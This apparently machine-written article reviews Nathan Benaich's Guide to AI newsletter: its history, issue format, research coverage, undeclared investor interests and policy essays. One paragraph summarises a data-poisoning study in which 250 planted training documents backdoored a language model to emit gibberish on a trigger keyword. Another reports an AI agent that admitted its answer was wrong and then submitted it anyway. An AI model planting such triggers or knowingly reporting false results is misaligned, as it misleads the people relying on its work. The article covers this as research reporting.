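# Nathan Benaich's Guide to AI newsletter

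## Origin, readers and layout of the newsletter

Guide to AI is a free email newsletter in which the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich covers recent news about artificial intelligence: research papers, the big AI companies, government policy, and startups that have raised money or been acquired. It began in 2015 and has been called State of AI since November 2025. A typical issue covers about a month and runs to several thousand words. Benaich, who calls the newsletter "editorialized", picks the stories and gives his opinion of them.

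Benaich (2026) writes in *State of AI Report 2026* that he came to AI through a PhD in cancer research and computational biology and has invested in AI companies since 2013. He has published the report, a free slide deck on the year in AI, annually since 2018. He also founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that looks for what it calls "AI-first" companies, mainly in Europe and North America. In Martin's *Interview with Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital* (2024), he defines these as companies whose product would not work without AI.

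The firm raised a $121 million fund in September 2023 and announced another, of $232 million, in March 2026. The *State of AI newsletter* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists the second announcement among the newsletter's posts, between the February and April issues. The funds matter to readers because Benaich makes his living by investing in the industry he reports on, and some of the companies he backs appear in the issues.

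### Ten years of issues

Benaich told Martin that the first issue was "an unsolicited email to six friends" in 2015. He said this nine years later, and the email does not seem to be online, but the date fits the numbering of later issues. The oldest issue that is easy to find, Benaich's *News in artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2016), covers 2 June to 11 July 2016. By January 2017 he had reached number 17, which survives as HackerNoon's *News in AI and machine learning* (2017). If each issue covered about five weeks, the first would date from the middle of 2015.

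Number 17 would look familiar to a subscriber today. It opens with notices about a trip to San Francisco and the next meetup. Technology news follows, including a separate "department" for driverless cars, then sections on the big companies and policy, summaries of four research papers, and a list of resources. It ends with financings and exits. Benaich worked for another investor, Playfair Capital, at the time, and he said so when he listed a financing of Starship Technologies, a delivery-robot maker that Playfair had backed.

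By the spring of 2019 he was writing from Air Street Capital, and the newsletter had become a quarterly, with an issue titled *Your guide to AI in Q1 2019* (Benaich, 2019). An audio version followed in March 2021. The podcast list of Air Street Press, the firm's Substack publication, has four audio issues from that spring and then none until April 2024. Benaich still records them, and the audio version of the April 2026 issue, released on 12 April, lasts 37 minutes (Benaich, *Air Street Press*).

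Air Street Press opened early in 2024. It gathers everything the firm writes: essays, policy memos, news of its investments, invitations to events, the annual report and the newsletter. Most posts from before 2024 have a last-modified date of 3 or 4 February 2024 in the site map, so the firm probably moved its older posts there all at once. The newsletter also kept a separate Substack page under Benaich's name, and new issues go up on both, which makes the audience harder to count.

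Benaich has written some issues with co-authors. The link directory Upcarta credits the March 2023 issue to him and Othmane Sebbouh. In the *Guide to AI* archive, Alex Chalmers shares the byline on the November 2024, December 2024 and January 2025 issues. Benaich is the only author listed from March 2025 on.

### A new name, applied backwards

Air Street Press (2025) introduced the newsletter's November 2025 issue as the State of AI, "formerly known as Guide to AI". Three weeks later, the opening of the December issue, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2025), no longer included this explanation.

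Benaich then put the new name on the old issues too. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2025), a list of the firm's posts from about May 2025, has "Your guide to AI: April 2025", and the same wording for March and for January/February. The newsletter's own archive still had those old titles in July. In a copy of Benaich's *Guide to AI* archive from after 30 November, the April issue is titled "State of AI: April 2025 newsletter", and the issues from May to August follow the same pattern. The greetings in the preview lines under the titles also use the name "the State of AI newsletter", which it did not yet have when those issues went out, so Benaich seems to have edited the greetings as well as the titles.

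According to the site map, fourteen issues from 2022 to 2024 last changed on 10 November 2025, the day after the "formerly known as" issue. Most of the others last changed on 30 November, the day the next issue came out. These dates show only that something on each page changed, but the web addresses of all these issues now contain "state-of-ai", so the addresses were probably changed then.

An old issue's title online may differ from the one subscribers received, which matters a little to anyone citing it. A bigger problem is that the newsletter and the annual report now share a name. An older Air Street Press welcome page used "State of AI" for the annual report and "Guide to AI" for the monthly survey. The firm itself now uses the names inconsistently. It published the audio version of the April 2026 issue as "State of AI Report: 2026 newsletter", but its podcast description still advertises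 the "Guide to AI monthly newsletter".

### Monthly, more or less

Benaich describes the newsletter as monthly, and did so again on 8 October 2026 when he invited readers of *The State of AI Report 2026* to subscribe (Benaich, 2026). That description is roughly accurate for 2024 and 2025. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2024) lists ten issues, one for every month except January and October, and there were nine issues in 2025.

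The autumn gap is clearly due to the annual report, which comes out in early October. In 2025 the gap was long, from 3 August to 9 November, and midway through it Benaich asked readers to fill in a survey for the report.

The newsletter appeared less often in 2026. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2026), a list of the year's posts captured on 24 October, includes only three issues, for February, April and May. The April issue covered more than two months, from 1 February to 7 April. The list is good evidence that no other issue came out before it was captured. Web searches in early December also found nothing after May, but they are weak evidence that no later issue exists. Work on the annual report can hardly explain the whole gap, since Benaich published issues in June, July and August in both previous years. The firm also published 29 other posts between the May issue and the capture of the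 list, including essays on scientific research by AI and on European defence, several announcements about portfolio companies, and the annual report itself. It is unclear why the newsletter did not appear alongside them. Readers who subscribed for a monthly survey got very little of one in the second half of 2026, when AI news was coming unusually fast.

### Who reads it

The best-known figure for the newsletter's audience is "more than 25,000" subscribers. Martin, himself an investor, gives it without a source in the introduction to the March 2024 interview. Presumably it came from Benaich. An older and even vaguer figure is over 7,600 "AI practitioners" after two and a half years. It comes from an undated advertisement on the product-launch site Product Hunt, preserved as hunted.space's *nathan.ai newsletter*. If those two and a half years began in 2015, the advertisement dates from late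 2017 or 2018, and the list then more than tripled in about six years. Both figures are believable, but both come from people with an interest in reporting a large audience.

There is no equally clear current figure. Reletter offers a subscriber count only to paying customers. The firm's own review of 2025, Air Street Press' *Air Street Capital*, reports over half a million views of Air Street Press in the year, up almost 50%, which would put 2024 at around 340,000. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 25,000 to show growth in the newsletter, because they count page views rather than people and cover the whole site, including the annual report, which is probably the firm's biggest draw.

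On the newsletter's Substack page, the issues from April to December 2025 had between 8 and 15 likes each, while the post announcing that year's annual report had 39. The difference is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that the report gets most of the attention. The low totals are a poor measure of how many people read an issue, because people who read in their inbox rarely like a post.

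Benaich told Martin that researchers and practitioners often lack the time to follow AI outside their immediate field, and that they want opinions as well as a list of papers and startups. He also said that years of reading research help him judge "potential ideas", which in his job means companies to invest in. In the 2019 issue he asked readers to reply if they were building AI products or thinking about a career move into startups, and he still ends his notices by asking people what they are up to. Since the newsletter is free, the firm presumably benefits through reputation and replies like these, because a founder who has read Benaich for years is more likely to write to him when raising money.

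### What is in an issue

Each issue is titled with the month it goes out and mostly covers news from the month before. So the May 2026 issue, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), covers April.

It opens with four notices, all about the firm's own business. The first advertises Benaich's annual conference in London, the Research and Applied AI Summit. He lists four speakers, including a co-founder of Odyssey, but doesn't mention that he has invested in the company. The second notice shares good news from two portfolio companies, Profluent, which uses AI to design proteins, and the robotics company Sereact. The third announces a meetup in New York, and the fourth is a call for research analysts to work on the annual report.

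Four pieces of commentary follow, each two to four paragraphs long. In this issue they are about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, the renegotiated deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, Chinese coding models, and experiments that put AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to work in markets. Here Benaich does declare an interest, labelling General Reasoning, which ran one of the market experiments, "an Air Street portfolio company".

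Eight research summaries follow. Each consists of the paper's title, the institutions behind it, and one dense paragraph that describes the method, gives the main numbers and usually ends with a verdict. Five of the eight are about agents. Together, the commentary and research make up well over half of the issue.

The business news has two parts. "Investments" starts with an overview and then groups the month's financings by sector, from the leading AI labs to defence and healthcare. "Exits" is investors' term for getting their money out, normally when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. Benaich uses the word loosely. The five deals he picks out include an option SpaceX took to buy the coding company Cursor at a later date and a purchase by Meta that the Chinese government blocked, neither of which had returned money to investors by the time he wrote.

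The issue ends with a six-point summary, "This issue at a glance", and a list of five questions about what might happen next, "What to watch in May and Q2". Some of the news has already appeared several times by then. The merger of two AI companies, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, comes up three times in the business sections alone, twice in nearly the same words. The summary is also a little unreliable. It lists three Chinese labs that released coding models within twelve days, while the commentary includes four. It is more useful as an index to the issue than as a substitute for reading it.

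The November 2025 issue follows the same structure, with notices, four pieces of commentary, research, investments and exits, but it ends without a summary or questions. Its research section is twice as long, at sixteen papers, and covers a much wider range of topics, including protein design, fusion reactor control, brain signals and 3D vision for self-driving cars. The May selection mostly covers agents and how to train them.

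The financing sections differ even more. In November, Air Street Press listed 26 financings, one per line, giving each company's business, the sum raised and usually the main investors. They range from $2 billion for the AI lab Reflection AI to $20 million for a maker of sales software. The May issue covers fewer companies, with more narrative, and gives most of the space to the giant rounds. The November format is a better record of which startups raised money, but the May format is easier to read in one sitting.

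The November list also shows that Benaich does not label all his interests. In the commentary he identifies Poolside, which was planning a huge data centre in Texas, as an Air Street portfolio company, but the list of financings includes a $1.38 billion round for Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI, without a label. His stake in Crusoe is outside the Air Street funds. In the firm's review of 2025, he counts the company as part of "my angel and pre-Air Street portfolio".

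## How it reports research, AI progress and company news

### Research summaries

A typical research summary describes the method, gives the main numbers and ends with a sentence on why the result matters. One four-sentence summary in Air Street Press' November 2025 issue covers data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in the text that a language model is trained on. Researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish whenever a chosen keyword appeared, and that large models were no safer than small ones. Benaich concludes that companies training on web text need to be more careful with their data.

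The five issues from November 2025 to May 2026 contain 61 of these summaries. Most are about language models and the agents built on them. Eight are about biology or medicine, and about as many cover robots, self-driving cars or virtual worlds. Two studies appear twice. Air Street Press summarised a trial of AI help for cardiologists in February and again in April, with the same percentages. The November and December issues both describe Anthropic's experiments on whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its internal activity. Benaich doesn't refer to the earlier summary in either case, so he may not have noticed the repetition.

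About ten of the 61 mention a limitation of the method or the evidence, excluding papers whose main finding is that AI fails at something. Some of these caveats are very good. In April he praised a theory that predicts how fast language models improve with more data, then asked whether it would hold at industrial scale, since the researchers had tested it only on small academic datasets. More often he gives only the researchers' own account of their result, and this can leave out a lot, as it did in a summary from May 2026.

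### The Jena study of AI scientists

Air Street Press presented *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) as "an empirical pushback" against the many launches of "AI scientists", agents meant to do research on their own. The research team came from the University of Jena and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, but the newsletter names only Jena.

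The team tested agents in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form a hypothesis and test it. In one, the agent has to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and doing flame tests before the liquid runs out. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that sends the model its prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results.

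Benaich's numbers all match the paper's abstract. The study included more than 25,000 runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (records of what an agent did) and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. The base model accounted for 41.4% of explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the abstract is very compressed, and the full paper supports a weaker reading of several of these figures.

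The 41.4% figure comes from a statistical model that Ríos-García and colleagues fitted to predict which tasks the agents would complete. They first quizzed each AI model to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. Reasoning ability, as measured by these quizzes, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model could explain, and the choice and breadth of the task accounted for another 30.1%.

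The 68% comes from 626 traces, far fewer than 25,000, and all of them used the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace, and human experts who checked a sample of 25 agreed with almost all of its labels. A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent collected any evidence that it never used, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, had the highest rate, at 81%, while the much weaker GPT-OSS had a rate of 35%. Claude made more tool calls, which probably gave it more results to leave unused. The rate was also higher on routine procedures, where the agents did well, than on tasks that needed hypotheses.

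The low rate of belief revision and some of the individual traces are better evidence of bad reasoning. In one trace, an agent proposed a molecule, simulated its spectrum and found six hydrogen atoms where the real data had three. It wrote that the molecule must be wrong, but then submitted it as its final answer anyway, saying that simulations can have errors.

The most serious omission is that Benaich doesn't name the models the team tested, which were GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and the open-weight GPT-OSS. The same issue discusses GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader could easily assume that the failures came from models of that generation.

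Benaich also made the conclusion stronger by dropping the word "alone" from the abstract's claim that scaffold engineering "alone" cannot repair the failures. The researchers had compared two simple scaffolds that do almost the same job, and they acknowledge that their scores only "bound what minimal scaffolds achieve". They also gave some agents most of a successful earlier run to continue from. Benaich, again following the abstract, reports that the same failures recurred. On the hard tasks, however, these agents succeeded more often when they had nearly the whole run.

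A month earlier, in the April issue on Air Street Press, Benaich had suggested almost the opposite, that "the model wrapper matters as much as the weights". He was covering Meta-Harness, a system that automatically rewrites the software around a model. Its developers found that different wrappers around one fixed model could produce a sixfold difference in performance. Neither summary mentions the other. By October he had apparently settled on the more optimistic view. In his letter introducing the annual report, he cites a study in which better tools, context and feedback raised the coding model GLM-5.1 from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 programming tasks, with no change to the model.

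Later research on AI scientists is mixed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes agents record each hypothesis, test and change of belief. Agents that only planned their work never explicitly updated a belief, while agents using the protocol updated beliefs in both directions. This scaffold produced some of the behaviour that the Jena team found missing, although recording a change of mind doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models updated probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires when the problem determined the right answer. Yet *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on biological data but only 41% on a stricter score, which tests whether the answer rests on the evidence supplied. When the researchers changed the evidence, the agents often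 kept their original answer. Hiding the gene names made them more responsive. I think current models can follow evidence but often don't when they think they already know the answer.

Meanwhile AI has produced major research results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had solved a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, Kahn (2026) wrote that there were "troubling questions" about how the company had done it. Benaich notes that the research group Epoch AI has recorded solutions to nine problems in its collection of open mathematical problems, four of which AI found autonomously. The Jena team's worry matters least in mathematics, because anyone with the expertise can check a proof, however the machine arrived at it. It matters much more in biology, where an agent that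 ignores the data may go uncorrected until somebody runs an experiment. Benaich's verdict that AI scientist papers document "workflow execution dressed up as inquiry" was too sweeping for the evidence he had, and the mathematical results have since made it look even less justified.

### Had China caught up in coding?

In the same issue, Benaich wrote that it was "no longer defensible" to put China six to nine months behind in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job on its own. Four Chinese labs had released open-weight coding models within twelve days, each costing at most a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

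Benaich cites two evaluations that seem to disagree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own documentation put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. He accepts both, because the government's figure combines several subjects and his claim is only about coding. This is reasonable, but it means his claim relies heavily on the developer's own tests. Even DeepSeek's figures imply a lag of roughly two months, because those two American models came out in February and March and newer ones were already available.

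His other evidence is mixed. Three of the Chinese models scored between 56% and 59% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. According to the Air Street Press issue for April, Opus 4.6 had scored 53.4%, which supports him, but Claude Mythos Preview had scored 77.8%. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos. The Chinese labs had therefore come close to the models that anyone could buy, but were still about 20 points behind the best model. The May issue doesn't give the Mythos score, but it does mention that Zhipu's shares rose 15.92% on the day it launched its model, which is mainly evidence of what investors thought.

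OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro over the summer. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) listed the audit in a July roundup, alongside concerns about broken tasks and whether passing solutions would be maintainable.

At the end of Air Street Press's May issue, Benaich asked whether open-weight models would overtake Western ones or stop at parity. He wanted to see the next Chinese releases judged on long coding jobs rather than on aggregate scores. Such results would have supported his claim better than the ones he had. In his October letter, he described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in May that "several of the best models are Chinese".

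### The dog's cancer vaccine

In the April issue, Benaich gave just four sentences to a story he thought might prove the most lasting of the period. An Australian technology entrepreneur with no biology degree used ChatGPT and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to design a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine for his rescue dog, and most of the tumours shrank.

The item names no scientist, laboratory or vet, and quotes nobody who worked on the case. Making such a vaccine involves sequencing the tumour, choosing mutations that the immune system might recognise, manufacturing the mRNA and treating the animal. A chatbot can help with the planning and analysis, but it can't do the laboratory work. Readers can't tell who made the important decisions, or how far specialists had to correct the entrepreneur's design.

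The wording also shifts. In the text, the owner designed the vaccine with two AI tools, but in the subtitle it was "designed by ChatGPT". In the text, it is the first bespoke cancer vaccine for a dog, but the claim in the closing summary is narrower, that it was the first personalised mRNA one. The report of shrinking tumours is based on one dog with no comparison, and Benaich doesn't mention whether the dog was receiving other treatment. The story illustrates fairly well how AI can help a determined amateur get into a technical field, but Benaich should have said that it is very weak medical evidence.

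### Deals and revenue

The lists of funding rounds and acquisitions contain more checkable facts than any other part of an issue, but also some plain mistakes. In February, Air Street Press reported that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had raised $300 million in a Series B round led by Sequoia. In April, it reported the same round, at the same $1.25 billion valuation, as $150 million led by B Capital. The two issues also name different investors for a $255 million round at Fundamental, a data-analysis company. Air Street Press corrected neither discrepancy. Several other deals appear in both lists, so anyone adding up the rounds would count some of the money twice. The lists are useful for hearing about companies, but anyone citing a figure should find the original announcement.

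Benaich is more careful with revenue, where his experience as an investor helps. In April he reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to over $30 billion. Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects revenue from a recent period over a whole year, so a company growing this fast has so far earned much less than that figure.

He then explained why Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's, crediting an analysis by Ethan Choi of the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Both companies sell some of their models through cloud providers, which keep a share of the price. By Choi's account, if a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 (gross revenue) and OpenAI counts $80 (net revenue). Benaich could have mentioned that Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, but the point is still useful.

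If half of Anthropic's sales came through providers that kept 20%, its $30 billion would be $27 billion under OpenAI's method, which excludes the providers' share. If all its sales came through them, the figure would be $24 billion. The difference in accounting could change which company is ahead at a given moment, but it can't explain a doubling in two months.

In October, Benaich added the two companies' run rates together to get $105 billion, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year, without repeating the earlier caveat about the difference in accounting. Anthropic accounts for a large part of that growth. This Week in NLP, a news roundup, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July.

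### Is AI spending a bubble?

Benaich has repeatedly defended heavy investment in AI. In the November 2025 issue he wrote that research was delivering real breakthroughs, businesses were adopting AI, and the labs and cloud companies already had huge revenues. He added that even if companies built too much, costs would fall and the chip factories and power supply would remain. He recommended an essay by his own firm and another from the business newsletter Stratechery.

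That last argument doesn't really count against a bubble, because investors can lose most of their money on something that stays useful for decades. The Stratechery essay is itself titled "The benefits of bubbles". A venture capitalist's clients mostly care about whether the people paying for the building get their money back, rather than whether society gains from it.

In December, Air Street Press offered Nvidia's quarterly results as the "cleanest single datapoint". Revenue had reached $57.0 billion, up 62% in a year. Inventories had also grown, which some commentators took as a warning, but Benaich cited an analysis showing that the growth was in raw materials and unfinished goods, while stocks of finished products had fallen. This is good evidence that customers wanted the chips, but not that they will earn back what they spent, because a supplier's sales would be just as strong during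 a bubble.

The newsletter gives little space to the opposing case. The November issue has one sentence on it, which cites the Bank of England's warning that valuations resembled those of the dot-com bubble and the contrary view of Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve. A more specific worry is that the same companies invest in, supply and buy from one another. When Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Sales funded by the seller's own investment are weaker evidence of independent demand, and one company's trouble can spread to the others. Benaich reports these deals in detail but does not draw that conclusion. By July 2026 the rating agency Moody's was warning of new risks from an "AI money loop", according to a headline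 collected by Best Practice AI (2026).

Demand has grown much since Benaich made his argument, and Anthropic reportedly projected its first profitable quarter for June 2026, as This Week in NLP noted. But Benaich puts the 2026 capital spending of four American cloud giants at roughly $733 billion, about seven times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies have many other customers, so this comparison doesn't measure profit, but it does show how much future growth the spending assumes. Events so far have favoured Benaich, but the question is still open.

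### The investor's own companies

Benaich would lose money if AI valuations collapsed, and he doesn't remind readers of this when he discusses a bubble. He does often declare his financial interest in particular companies. In December he wrote that Profluent's $106 million round had "significant participation from me at Air Street :)", and he identified both companies in Poolside's purchase of Fern Labs as his investments.

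The newsletter tends to label portfolio companies beside deals but not elsewhere. The research section of the same December issue summarises a Profluent paper, including its claim to beat rival protein models, without a label. The issue also calls the quality of a Black Forest Labs image model "unmatched" relative to its cost. The February issue labels Black Forest Labs a portfolio company, though it isn't clear whether Air Street already held the stake in December. February's opening notices also label Synthesia, a maker of AI video tools, but its $200 million round appears further down without the label. The newsletter covered a research paper from Wayve, the self-driving company, in November and its $1.2 billion round in April, both without a label. Benaich named Wayve among his investments in October.

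KellyBench shows why a label may not be enough. General Reasoning, a portfolio company, gave AI agents money to bet on a 38-week season of Premier League football. The name presumably refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake given the odds and the estimated chance of winning. A gambler who overestimates that chance will stake too much, and can go broke even with some good picks. Every model lost money on average, and the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 32.6% for the sophistication of its approach.

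Benaich concludes that existing benchmarks overstate what AI can do. That may well be true, but it also suits a company that is promoting a harder benchmark. He gives no results for human bettors, most of whom also lose to bookmakers. He introduces the experiment as a test in "live" markets, then explains that it used historical data. In the text, only 3 of 24 runs are described as "avoiding ruin", but in the summary the other 21 finish "in the red", which is a much milder outcome. A sceptical editor would have caught these problems, and Benaich's stake in the company makes it harder for him to be sceptical.

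In its review of the 2025 annual report, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest". The report's website, State of AI, nevertheless describes it as "independent".

Having an investor write the newsletter has advantages. Benaich talks to founders, understands how companies present their revenue, and has the scientific training to read a protein-design paper. He warned that the data company Databricks might be counting older products under a new name as AI revenue. In the five issues, he never shows that kind of suspicion toward a company he labels as one of his investments. Bias is most likely in what he chooses to cover and how closely he examines it, and labeling his investments can't correct for either.

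Poolside is the clearest case. In November 2025 Benaich announced the company's Project Horizon, a two-gigawatt data-centre campus in West Texas, with the cloud company CoreWeave as anchor tenant and more than 40,000 Nvidia chips on the way. He disclosed his stake in Poolside, repeated the founders' case for owning the whole supply chain, and raised no doubts about whether a startup could finance and build something so large. The December issue reports Poolside's purchase of Fern Labs, but neither it nor the next three issues mention what happened to the campus.

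## What it says about government policy and AI safety

Benaich gives short verdicts on policy news in the newsletter and publishes longer arguments as separate essays on Air Street Press. The essays openly advocate policies and use "we" to mean the firm, so they are the better guide to what Air Street wants from governments.

### Light regulation and open models

Shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, Air Street Press published an essay defending the British plan to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. The medicines regulator would handle medical AI, the Information Commissioner would handle privacy, and a central team would watch for new risks. The firm argued that the danger of a general-purpose technology depends on its use, which specialists in each field understand best. It pointed out that Britain never passed a general law on personal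 computers but did pass the Computer Misuse Act in response to specific problems. The EU had drafted its AI Act before the boom in large general-purpose models, and had to add rules for them late and in a hurry.

The firm admitted that, as an investor in AI companies, it was "sceptical of the most pessimistic narratives". It also conceded that existing regulators were short of expertise and might struggle to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

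Benaich and two co-authors covered the summit itself in Air Street Press' *State of AI November 2023* (2023). They were fairly generous, writing that it had "defied expectations" when much of the political press was hoping for an embarrassment. They were less convinced by biorisk, the fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and recommended a sceptical essay by the anonymous blogger 1a3orn. They also objected to regulation by numerical threshold. When the US banned exports to China of chips above a certain performance level, Nvidia designed chips just below the limit. President Biden's new executive order used a threshold for training AI models, and they expected companies to adapt to that too.

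Air Street Press' *The case for open source AI* set out the firm's case for open models in early 2024. It argued that suppliers can change closed models without warning the startups that rent them, and that if only a few companies own the best models, they can charge what they like. Outside researchers can also inspect an open model for flaws. On misuse, the firm put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argued that instructions for bioweapons already exist in books, but that following them requires a laboratory. It also cited a RAND study that found language models no more helpful than search engines for planning a biological attack.

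Benaich later wrote in *The cathedral and the bazaar* that "Openness is not a strategy", but he was discussing research and commercial success and did not withdraw the case against restrictions. The laboratory argument is reasonable for biology but much weaker for hacking, where a model can carry out the attack itself.

### The California bill

The firm's most detailed policy essay is about SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the state Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May.

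*California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, published by Air Street Press in June 2024, first objects to the bill's definition of a covered model. The bill applied to any model trained with enough computation to be expected to match one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording was presumably meant to account for better training methods, which let later models reach the same ability with less computation. But models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability. If somebody trained a huge model badly, much smaller ones would match it, and the law might then cover them too. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the firm had also complained in 2023 that companies adapt to fixed thresholds. Together, the two objections leave legislators with few ways to decide which models to cover.

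The second objection is that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. Developers would also have to show that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage, a standard the firm thought would be hard for a good library to meet.

Most of the essay addresses the bill's opponents, and this part is better. Many of them had accused big technology companies of using safety as an excuse to crush smaller rivals. The firm calls this a "loser argument" because it takes too long to explain and insults the legislators whom opponents need to persuade. The big companies also hadn't lobbied for this bill. Another popular argument was that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. The firm replies that governments regulate plenty of technologies directly, including radio frequencies and engines. That is correct, but it undercuts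 the firm's 2023 essay, which praised Britain for regulating AI by its uses. The firm also changed its account of GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It wrote in 2023 that Big Tech had "welcomed" the law, but in 2024 that Big Tech would have killed it if it could.

The firm advised opponents to assume good faith, collect evidence from founders, spend less time on X and propose alternatives. It covered its own alternatives in only one sentence, suggesting more capable regulators, clearer liability and a focus on high-risk uses. One reader complained in the comments that the essay never discusses what is good about the bill, and argued that an imperfect law is better than nothing if legislators can improve it.

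Wiener directed his public replies at larger investors. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) accused the two firms of spreading false claims among startup founders. He also went to Y Combinator's headquarters and told a sceptical audience, "I support open source," according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. In August, his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that innovation and public safety were complementary. The bill's supporters wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that protecting startups and open source was one of its goals. The bill also included a public computing cloud for developers and academics who could not afford their own.

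The two sides of the SB 1047 debate were partly talking about different clauses. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, described the bill's safeguards as mostly a duty to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That is not much to ask of a company training one of the world's largest models. Liability is a harder issue, because a developer who releases a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them. Wiener's support for open source was no doubt sincere, but liability still gave a company like Meta an incentive to stop releasing models.

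Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later the legislature passed a milder successor, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The outcome in California matched the June essay's prediction that opponents could soften safety laws but not stop them altogether.

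### Computing power as national infrastructure

In the newsletter, Benaich returns most often to a different policy question, whether governments are building enough. In the November 2025 issue on Air Street Press, he discussed three efforts under the heading "AI as national infrastructure". The US Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD planned two supercomputers for about $1 billion. Saudi Arabia wanted to raise its share of the world's AI computing from under 1% to about 6%. The European Commission had announced "Apply AI", a €1 billion plan to get AI into industries such as healthcare and manufacturing.

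Benaich called the European plan "negligible" next to the hundreds of billions being spent in the US and Asia, and said it risked being symbolic. But the American spending is mostly private, while Apply AI is a public programme to encourage the use of AI. The Department of Energy's project cost about the same as Apply AI, and Benaich took it as a sign of American conviction. His better points are that Europe has expensive energy and slow buyers, and that American companies dominate its cloud market. A larger subsidy wouldn't fix most of these problems. Benaich's firm also has an interest here, since the same issue advertises its partnership with Nvidia in a £2 billion push to develop AI in Britain.

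In the May 2026 issue on Air Street Press, Benaich described OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's plan for a "superintelligence New Deal", with public money for construction and guaranteed government purchases. He wrote that Washington had moved in one quarter from "deceleration" to the logistics of a "Bureau of Compute". That shift is hard to believe, because his firm had written sixteen months earlier that the incoming Trump administration was unlikely to worry much about safety.

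In the February 2026 issue on Air Street Press, Benaich treats local opposition to data centres chiefly as an obstacle. At least 11 states had proposed restrictions by then, which he calls "NIMBYism" and a bottleneck. He gives some of the opponents' reasons. For example, a New York proposal to stop issuing permits for three years followed a tripling of electricity demand in one year. He doesn't discuss whether the opponents might be right.

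### Is AI still an existential risk?

Air Street Press published *Vibe shifts: is AI still an existential risk?* in January 2025. The essay tries to explain why the argument about safety was much calmer than in 2023, even though the firm's latest annual report had included more safety research than ever.

It begins by arguing that safety advocates had won much of what they wanted. Britain had built a respected safety institute, and the leading labs were submitting models for testing before release and publishing a great deal of safety research. The firm says much of this research "isn't that scary", because many of the attacks it described were convoluted and would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory.

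The firm then lists predictions that had failed. Biorisk was still "more hypothetical than real", AI agents were too brittle for the most sophisticated malicious uses, and deepfakes had not wrecked any major election. The firm cites Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

The rest of the explanation is commercial and political. AI companies needed to raise money, and they saw from bills like California's what strong warnings could lead to. As Donald Trump's return became more likely, they presented themselves as champions of American values and opened their models to military use. The essay concludes that political and economic realities will prevail, however loud the debate on social media is.

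The firm never answers the question in the title of its piece. Only the failed predictions and the remarks about research bear on the size of the risk, and they concern what AI could do in 2024. None of the three failed predictions was about humans losing control of AI, which is the central fear. The commercial and political points explain why people stopped talking about the risk. A company may drop a correct warning because it frightens investors. Amara's law also counts against reassurance, since people underestimate long-term effects and an existential risk is one.

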